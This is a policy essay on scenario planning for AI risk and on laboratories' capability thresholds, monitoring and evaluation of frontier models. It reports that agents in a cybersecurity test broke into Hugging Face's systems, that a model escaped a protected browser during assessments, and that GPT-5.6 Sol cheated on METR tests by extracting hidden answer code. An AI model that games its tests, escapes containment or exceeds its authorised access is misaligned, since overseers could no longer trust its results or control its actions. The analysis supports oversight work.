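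In 2022, the European Central Bank ran a climate stress test of 104 large banks. Forty-one of them had to project their losses, which totalled about €70 billion across the short-term scenarios. The central bank warned that this considerably understated the risk, partly because the banks had poor data and their models captured little of the effect of climate change. Energy Monitor, a trade publication, reported that central banks' climate stress tests had produced far milder results than climate science would suggest. A low projected loss may therefore mean that the banks are safe or that their calculations leave out most of the damage.

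Planners for AI would find such figures even harder to produce, because they have nothing like the banks' decades of default records.

### Three rules for choosing

*Wind Tunnelling (also known as policy stress-testing)*, by New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, sensibly advises officials to prefer a policy that performs well in several plausible futures. But often one policy is best in some futures and another in the rest.

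Suppose a government is deciding how much to prepare for disruption from AI. It can wait, prepare in stages or prepare fully at once. The losses in the table are invented and include the cost of preparing and any damage. An option's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the loss from the best option in that scenario.

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress | Worst loss | Worst regret |
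|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Staged preparation | 10 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Full preparation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A minister who wants to minimize her worst possible loss would choose full preparation, because she could never lose more than 40. This rule suits someone who could not survive a large loss, but it is based only on the worst outcome of each option. She would lose 40 even in a future where she would have lost nothing by waiting.

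If she wants to minimize her largest possible regret, she would choose staged preparation. It costs 50 in the accelerated scenario, only 10 more than full preparation, and in the slow scenario it costs 10 more than waiting. This rule suits people who expect others to judge them later against what they could have done.

The third rule is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss, which requires a probability for each scenario. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the expected losses are about 46.7 for waiting, 26.7 for staged preparation and 40 for full preparation. Staged preparation is also best if she uses the economists' survey figures of 39% for slow, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid progress, which reduce its expected loss to 20.3. If slow and continued progress are equally likely, full preparation becomes the better choice only when the probability of accelerated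 progress is above about 71%.

Suppose someone adds an extreme scenario in which the government loses 1,000 if it waits, 600 with staged preparation and 300 with full preparation.

| Option | Loss in the extreme scenario | Worst loss in all four | Worst regret in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Staged preparation | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Full preparation | 300 | 300 | 40 |

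Full preparation now has both the smallest worst loss and the smallest worst regret. Neither rule uses probabilities, so the result is the same whether the chance of the extreme scenario is 50% or one in a million.

Under the expected-loss rule, the minister has to consider how likely the new scenario is. Let p be its chance, with the other three scenarios equally likely. Full preparation has the smaller expected loss if

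40(1 − p) + 300p < 26.7(1 − p) + 600p

which simplifies to 13.3(1 − p) < 300p. Full preparation is therefore better if p is above 13.3/313.3, or about 4.3%. With the economists' figures for the other three scenarios, the threshold is about 6.2%.

The threshold also depends on how bad the extreme scenario is. If every loss in it were ten times as large, a chance of about 0.4% would be enough to justify full preparation. If the loss in that scenario were only 200 greater under staged preparation than under full preparation, the chance would have to exceed about 6.3%. A 5% chance of superintelligence, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention, could support either policy, depending on the size of the losses.

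The person who chooses the most extreme scenario can thus decide the policy without mentioning it. A ministry that wants full preparation could ask the scenario writers to include an extreme case, and one that wants to save money could ask them to leave it out as implausible. Both could claim they were only following the rule. Officials should calculate the result with and without the extreme scenario, and tell ministers if it changes.

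### Making the choice depend less on one scenario

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts and officials first agree on the goals, the options, including a proposed plan, and the main uncertainties. A computer model then calculates how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and the analysts look for conditions shared by the futures in which the proposed plan fails. They then adjust the plan, or design a new one, and test it again.

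When RAND researchers applied the method to a water agency in Southern California, they found that its long-term plan became very costly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the supply of imported water, all at the same time. The agency could then discuss how likely that combination was, which is easier than putting a probability on every possible climate.

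In the invented example, an analyst would vary the losses and report the 4.3% threshold. Two ministers who put the chance of the extreme scenario at 1% and 3% could both accept staged preparation. They would have to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

The method requires specialists, time and a model that links policies to outcomes. Water agencies have such models, but nobody has a well-tested one for the effects of AI on jobs or cyberattacks. A bad model could repeat the same mistake in every one of a thousand runs. People also have to choose the range of futures, so the runs will omit any possibility that everyone overlooks. Robust plans often perform a little worse than the plan best suited to the future that actually happens. For example, staged preparation costs 10 if progress is slow, while waiting would have cost nothing.

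Planners can also make a decision in stages. In adaptive pathways, which the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot helped develop, they prepare a sequence of measures and agree in advance on the conditions for moving from one to the next. The Thames flood plan works this way.

Suppose the government pays 5 more in every scenario for a flexible version of staged preparation, in which it drafts emergency laws, trains staff and watches for agreed signposts. If the signposts appear, it can switch to full preparation fast enough to limit the loss in the extreme scenario to 330. Flexible preparation then costs 15, 25, 55 and 330 in the four scenarios. Its worst regret is 30, compared with 40 for full preparation. If the first three scenarios are equally likely, full preparation has a lower expected loss than flexible preparation only when the chance of the extreme scenario is above about 22%.

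| Chance of the extreme scenario | Option with the smallest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.8% | Ordinary staged preparation |
| About 1.8% to 22% | Flexible staged preparation |
| Above about 22% | Full preparation |

Ministers who disagree widely about the extreme scenario could therefore agree on the flexible plan. A minister who cared only about the worst loss would still choose full preparation, because its worst loss is 300, compared with 330 for the flexible plan.

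The benefit depends on the government switching in time, which may not be possible with AI. If it succeeded only half the time and otherwise lost 605, its average loss in the extreme scenario would be 467.5. Full preparation would then be better whenever the chance of that scenario exceeded about 4.7%, so most of the benefit would be gone.

Flexibility also creates political problems. The government has to pay trained staff who may have nothing urgent to do for years, and a later minister may cut the budget or refuse to act when the signposts appear. Automatic triggers would prevent some delays, but a false alarm could force the government into expensive measures it did not need.

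### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

There is little direct evidence that scenario planning leads to better decisions. Studies more often measure whether people change their minds. Phadnis and colleagues found that experts moved towards more flexible plans after a scenario workshop, but their experiments had no control group. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made people less sensitive to the wording of a choice. That is a benefit, but it may not carry over to officials who have to defend their choices to a finance ministry.

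Organisations that run exercises usually describe them as successful. The Environment Agency reported that its workshop helped staff set priorities and learn to use scenarios, but it did not compare the results with those of an ordinary meeting. The NGFS scenarios are popular, and a user survey by NGFS (2023) drew 213 responses from 57 countries. But a regulator could find the scenarios useful for meeting a reporting requirement even if no bank changed its lending.

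Officials can also find real problems in an exercise and then fail to fix them. In 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found serious weaknesses, including in social care. Much of the recommended work was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because officials had planned mainly for influenza.

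Governments could get better evidence fairly cheaply. A department with twenty similar policies to review could randomly choose ten for a two-hour stress test and give the other ten teams two hours for an ordinary discussion. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used scenarios could then count the serious weaknesses each team found, and check a year later how many it had fixed. This would show whether scenarios added anything to an ordinary discussion, but not whether the policies succeeded in 2030.

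## How AI laboratories plan for more capable models

AI laboratories mostly use safety frameworks instead of sets of scenarios. These frameworks apply to one model at a time and are built on capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, meaning it can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or develops it further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then tighten security around the model and add protections against misuse before releasing it. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological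 weapon without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards.

### Thresholds compared with scenarios

| | Capability threshold | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Test results and expert judgement about one model | Assumptions about capability, deployment, politics and other factors |
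| Date | Not needed | Usually a stated year |
| What it triggers | Security measures, limits on release or a halt to development | Nothing automatically; planners use it to test their plans |
| What it leaves out | Most of what happens outside the company | What a particular model can do today |

A company can adopt a threshold without agreeing on when a model will cross it, which helps because nobody can forecast AI progress well. But if good safeguards take a year to build and a model crosses the threshold in three months, the company has to stop or go ahead without them. OpenAI therefore says it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross the threshold.

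Thresholds also cover only some kinds of harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be covered, the harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and someone must be able to identify a causal pathway to it, much as climate modellers require of a plausible scenario. Mass unemployment like that in the British Transformation Economy scenario could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably not be covered, because it would build up over years and governments could respond.

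One clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is sensible if the danger exists whatever OpenAI does. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful company's safeguards would become the minimum for the rest.

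### Anthropic's roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026. By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. The policy still has thresholds, but it relies more on two types of regular publications. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the safety work the company intends to do, and Risk Reports assess the danger from its models. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

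Roadmap goals are targets with dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one from February 2026. The company wanted to have, by January 2027, an internal method for getting past its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to work at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success and reported finishing in October. Outsiders can check a goal like this more easily than a promise to be careful. But GovAI points out that the goals are "no hard commitments", and a company can meet every goal on time and still be unprepared if AI advances faster than it assumed.

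Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case as a series of claims. For example, it argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that catastrophic harm from an unknown, pervasive misalignment (goals that conflict with what the developers intended) is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Separate claims are easier for critics to challenge than a single verdict of "safe". However, readers tend to interpret phrases like "somewhat likely" differently, which matters more when the potential harm is catastrophic.

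The policy's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double the pace of progress, because they may still have to wait for chips.

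OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The response is also much stronger, since OpenAI's framework calls for a halt until safeguards are specified, while Anthropic commits under version 3.0 to pursuing the relevant roadmap goals. An official who hears that both companies have "a threshold for automated research" could easily miss these differences.

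### Google DeepMind's earlier warning level

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels, and applies some precautions before the model reaches it.

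In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate precautions when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

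An intermediate level gives staff more time to prepare, which partly solves the lead-time problem. But it helps only if models pass through the intermediate range slowly enough for someone to notice. If one new model jumped from below the intermediate level to above the critical one, the company would get both warnings at once.

### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't easily show that it lacks one. A model with a 3% chance of breaking into a well-protected computer on each attempt would still fail all 100 attempts in a test about 5% of the time. A criminal who ran the same model 1,000 times would expect about 30 successes. The criminal might also have better tools than the testers, or find instructions that work better. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

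Companies increasingly treat a model as having a dangerous capability until they have evidence that it does not, which is worst-case reasoning applied to one model. The main text of OpenAI's framework says that models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level need extreme caution, though it does not state the rule in quite this form.

The usual justification is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. In an invented example, delaying a release would cost a company $200 million, while releasing a model with the dangerous ability and no safeguards would cause $20 billion in damage. If the safeguards would prevent all the damage, the delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the model has the ability exceeds 1%. Much of the damage would fall on other people, so a company that counted only its own losses would choose a higher threshold.

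Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would always apply, because no test reduces the chance to zero. Staff have to decide how small a chance to ignore, as British risk planners do when they choose a reasonable worst case. The companies' frameworks would be clearer if they gave even a rough figure.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's then-current threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a good solution because staff could start examining the danger without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

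### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments.

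Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI introduced stricter security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then designated Astra Critical.

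In the same post, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. At first, it gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber work, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, so other protections, such as automated monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts, matter a great deal.

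The framework worked in that a test result led to costly action within days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold.

But OpenAI had to write much of its plan when it already needed one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the responses to Critical models were not yet specified. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, that the company was still rewriting it. Meanwhile, some work on Astra continued under the new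 controls. Whether this complied with the rule to halt development depends on whether those controls counted as a Critical standard, which was for OpenAI to decide.

The most serious incident of the summer also came from models that OpenAI had not designated Critical. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Afterwards OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every test or training run in which models used tools. Thresholds are more useful for preparing for a more capable model than for dealing with unexpected behavior from an existing one.

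A scenario exercise might have caught this. Staff could have imagined that a model rated High had escaped from a test, then asked who would notice and how quickly they could stop it. In an afternoon's discussion, they could have found that they needed a rule for when to pause the activity. OpenAI now expects staff to pause it if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the laboratories assume about the future

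The laboratories also publish assumptions about how AI will develop, mostly outside their frameworks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most explicit. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain when it will arrive, but find it plausible by 2030. They assume that developers will keep using broadly the same methods, that AI will not stop improving at human level, and that AI might speed up its own development.

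They also assume approximate continuity, meaning capability will not make large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it. This lets researchers test safety methods on today's models and improve them as AI advances. Capability could still rise very quickly if AI did most of the research, because a company might then fit ten years' worth of effort into a single year, even if each unit of effort brought only a small gain. A company that relies on continuity should therefore schedule its tests by how much effort and computing power it has added, as well as by the calendar.

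The assumption could also be wrong. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimates that AI's time horizon doubles roughly every four months. It projects that, if this continues, AI could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks, but it does not forecast that the trend will continue. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time gives about 80 hours at the beginning of 2027 and about 640 hours at the end, or two weeks to nearly four months of full-time work.

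OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system need not be superhuman, but it would be close to the "superhuman research-scientist agent" that OpenAI's own framework classes as Critical. Reaching the target might therefore require the company to halt development. Officials could reasonably ask OpenAI to show its safeguards for Critical-level self-improvement well before that date.

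The other sign of Critical self-improvement would come too late to give much warning. If AI progress ran at five times its 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI confirmed the speedup, the company would already have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the old pace.

Anthropic avoided this delay in November 2026 by basing its decision on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing for the company's planned share sale, in which the company declared its threshold for AI research met "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had published a safety document saying that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document assessed a specific model, while the filing was about where the company's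 research is going.

A company has more time to prepare for the models it expects if it acts before they exist. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a company's expectations about future models the way they can repeat a test on a released one.

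### Scenarios and dates under the EU's Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers to do something closer to scenario planning. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

The Code requires signatories to write an appropriate number of risk scenarios, in appropriate detail, for each serious risk they identify. It uses "scenario" more narrowly than government planners do. A risk scenario describes how a model could lead to a particular harm, for example by helping a small group shut down a water supply. It need not describe the economy or how many other companies have similar models.

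Developers must also define risk tiers, including at least one their model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

This duty addresses the main gap in threshold planning because it requires a company to estimate when it will reach its next threshold. If the company expects to get there in six to 18 months, and its new security system will take a year to build, it can see that the system may be late. The estimates would also let regulators compare developers, although each company defines its own thresholds, so two companies could give the same date for quite different abilities.

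The public may not see these estimates. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the Code and Californian law. It covers the four risks that the Code singles out, which are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

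### Whether to trust a developer's account

A developer's statements about the future can also help it sell products, raise money or influence laws. These incentives can bias its statements in different directions. A company looking for investors gains if people believe its AI will soon do most research, but just before a launch it gains if they believe the new model is safe. Anthropic's two November statements fit this pattern, since it described rapid progress in the prospectus but found the threshold unmet in the document for the released model. However, the statements also fit Zinner's innocent explanation, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of bias.

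California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth" over safety, and that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test these allegations. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control.

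Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees about the losses. Decisions like these are better evidence of sincerity than statements, though they don't show that a company's forecasts are accurate.

The best argument for listening to developers is that they see new models first. In early August, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known what Astra could do, so a government that relied on published tests would have been planning for weaker AI. But developers have no similar advantage in predicting how many hospitals will buy a model or how voters will react if it replaces their jobs, because early access only shows them what the model can do in the laboratory.

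Officials should give a developer's test results more weight than its predicted dates, and compare those dates with forecasts from people who have no stake in the company. Outside testers can help check the results. OpenAI has agreed to let METR and three other organisations examine its internal systems, including some unreleased models. METR will study the company's largest training run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

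The companies are still hard to compare because their thresholds differ. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared thresholds and said developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. It suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A common measure would make it harder for a company to choose a threshold that suits its own products. But perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. Two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer, so regulators would still need separate tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

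## Keeping a scenario set up to date

Unlike a capability threshold, which applies to whatever model comes next, a scenario set describes a particular year using evidence gathered up to a cutoff date. For the OECD scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues, that date was October 2025. In Progress Stalls, the slowest of these scenarios, the best AI systems of mid-2030 succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person four hours. METR had probably measured a system above that level before the paper came out in February 2026, and certainly had by the end of that month.

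### The slowest scenario against METR's measurements

| METR published the result in | System | 50% time horizon for software |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About one working week |

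The OECD paper started from GPT-5's time horizon and assumed one more doubling, which gives 4 hours 34 minutes, rounded in the paper to four hours. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5, slightly above the unrounded figure. METR raised its estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes in January, when it enlarged its collection of tasks, but a correction in March cut recent results by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes, between the paper's rounded and unrounded figures.

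METR's result for Opus 4.6 removed the doubt about whether models had passed the OECD level. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, and even 5 hours is above that level.

METR published results from a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure of one working week comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits it, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, to the news site The Information. If a working week is 40 hours and that pace continued, the best systems would pass 66 hours around February 2027. That is the level calculated earlier for Progress Slows in mid-2030. They would pass the 869 hours of Progress Continues in the spring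 of 2028.

Progress could still stall, but a stall now would be at about 40 hours, so the scenario needs a higher plateau. The software figures also provide no evidence about the paper's other levels, such as three minutes for simulated robotics.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, and OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks differ from METR's results. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the agents complete half of tasks that take a person roughly two hours, which is below the OECD's level for a stall.

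METR, however, times people who are new to a task, and they take longer than staff who know the project. The investor and writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that they take up to ten times as long, but argues that this can't fully explain why benchmarks give longer time horizons than real work. At an 80% success rate, he finds horizons of about 9 minutes on real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, so they would still be three or four times too long even if divided by ten.

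The best systems have passed the OECD's level on the measure the paper used, but perhaps not on the work OpenAI's staff give them. An official should update the number in the scenario without concluding that AI can now do a week of her own department's work.

Forecasters also had trouble keeping up. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. About a month later, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The November figure is close to the top of her range, although METR measured it on different tasks. Because she had published a range and a date, she could see within weeks that her median was probably too low. Hobbs and colleagues gave a level for 2030 but no path towards it, so in 2026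 their readers could check only the level itself.

### How old the evidence is

| Scenario set | Evidence up to | Published | Lag | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first set | Autumn 2023 | April 2025 | About 17 months | June 2026 |
| OECD | October 2025 | February 2026 | About 4 months | Not yet |
| UK, second set | February 2026 | June 2026 | About 4 months | Not yet |
| Climate scenarios for CMIP6, the previous round of model runs | 2014 | 2017 | About 3 years | 2026 |

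A four-month publication delay is short for an international organisation, but the time horizon has recently doubled in about that time. The Progress Stalls scenario allows only one doubling in five years, so the time horizon could grow by that much during an ordinary publication delay. During the 17-month delay to the first British set, the time horizon would have grown about 19-fold if it doubled every four months, or about fivefold if it doubled every seven.

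Publishing faster would help a little. An easier fix is to check METR's results in the week before publication and add a note if the best system has already passed one of the levels.

Climate scenarios go out of date more slowly than AI scenarios. Climate researchers dropped their highest emissions scenario, while AI systems overtook the OECD's lowest level. In both cases, technology progressed faster than those scenarios assumed, as solar panels and batteries got cheaper and AI improved.

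This isn't evidence that the top of the AI range is sound. The time horizon of the best system so far can only rise, so it can overtake a low scenario in any month. But a high scenario for 2030 can hardly fail until 2030 is close, because a fast year could still follow a slow one. Climate researchers took about 15 years to drop a top level of 8.5 watts per square metre, even though annual emissions can fall as well as rise.

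### Signposts that lead to a decision

A signpost is an observable event or measurement that planners agree in advance to treat as evidence that one scenario is coming about. It becomes a revision trigger if they also agree on what they will change when they see it. Without that agreement, an official can notice that the time horizon has passed some level and do nothing, or pick whichever measure supports what she already wanted to do.

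The three triggers below are illustrations. The thresholds are choices that a government would have to defend.

| | Slowest scenario overtaken | AI speeds up AI research | Firms hand over whole projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Lower end of METR's range for the 50% software time horizon | Lower end of an independent estimate of how much faster a leading developer improves its models | Share of firms that let AI finish projects without human review, from a national business survey |
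| Threshold | Above the slowest scenario's level for 2030 | Twice the earlier pace | 10% in two surveys in a row |
| Action | Writers restart that scenario from the new level within two months | Government pays for full preparation for a scenario like Take-Off | Employment ministry expands income support and retraining for care jobs |
| Position in November 2026 | Crossed in February for the OECD set | Not crossed: the lower end is 1.3 | Unknown until the survey asks |

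The first trigger uses the lower end of METR's range because single results are noisy. A rule based on the central estimate would have fired in December 2025, and the March correction might then have reversed it. Using the lower end would have delayed the trigger by two months.

Only someone with access to a company's internal data can check the second trigger. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises their conclusions. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which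 METR treated as very weak evidence. A government that had not chosen its measure in advance could have cited either the 1.3-fold or the 12-fold estimate.

METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the lower end should be 1.3 or 2. A government that wants to use such a trigger probably has to demand that its own staff see the unredacted version.

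Ministers could start drafting an emergency law when the central estimate reaches two, and it is now at about that level. But they should wait for stronger evidence before hiring hundreds of people.

The third trigger may fire late, because a business survey takes months to collect and firms could change their habits between rounds. Officials could add an event they would hear about at once, such as a large insurer offering cover for unsupervised agents.

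A scenario set also needs a signpost for slower progress. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year without any doubling would mean about three missed doublings. That would be a good reason to prepare more seriously for the slow scenarios, provided METR's tasks were still hard enough to show an improvement.

The laboratories' thresholds already work as triggers. According to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is the first the company has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, and OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far. But OpenAI measured the model itself. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September but stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Planners should therefore specify who decides whether a trigger has been met.

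### When the yardstick runs out

Measures of AI capability also go out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its newly enlarged collection of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems could already do almost all of them. Lee explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails, as well as tasks that it completes, to put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

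Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in its tests more often than any other public model it had measured in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts. The gap is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A trigger set at 66 hours would have been met under only one of the scoring rules.

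METR's November tasks let it measure more capable models, but most of the human completion times are now estimates, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models could still improve a lot on tasks like this, but there are too few such tasks to support a trend line.

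The success rates OpenAI reports for its agents on real work are also far from 100%, which makes them attractive as a signpost, but they depend on which tasks staff choose. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the average would be 52%. If researchers came to trust the agents more and gave them the harder kind four-fifths of the time, the average would fall to about 36%, even though the AI had not changed. OpenAI warns that the mix may have shifted. A usable signpost would use a fixed mix of tasks or a separate success rate for each kind.

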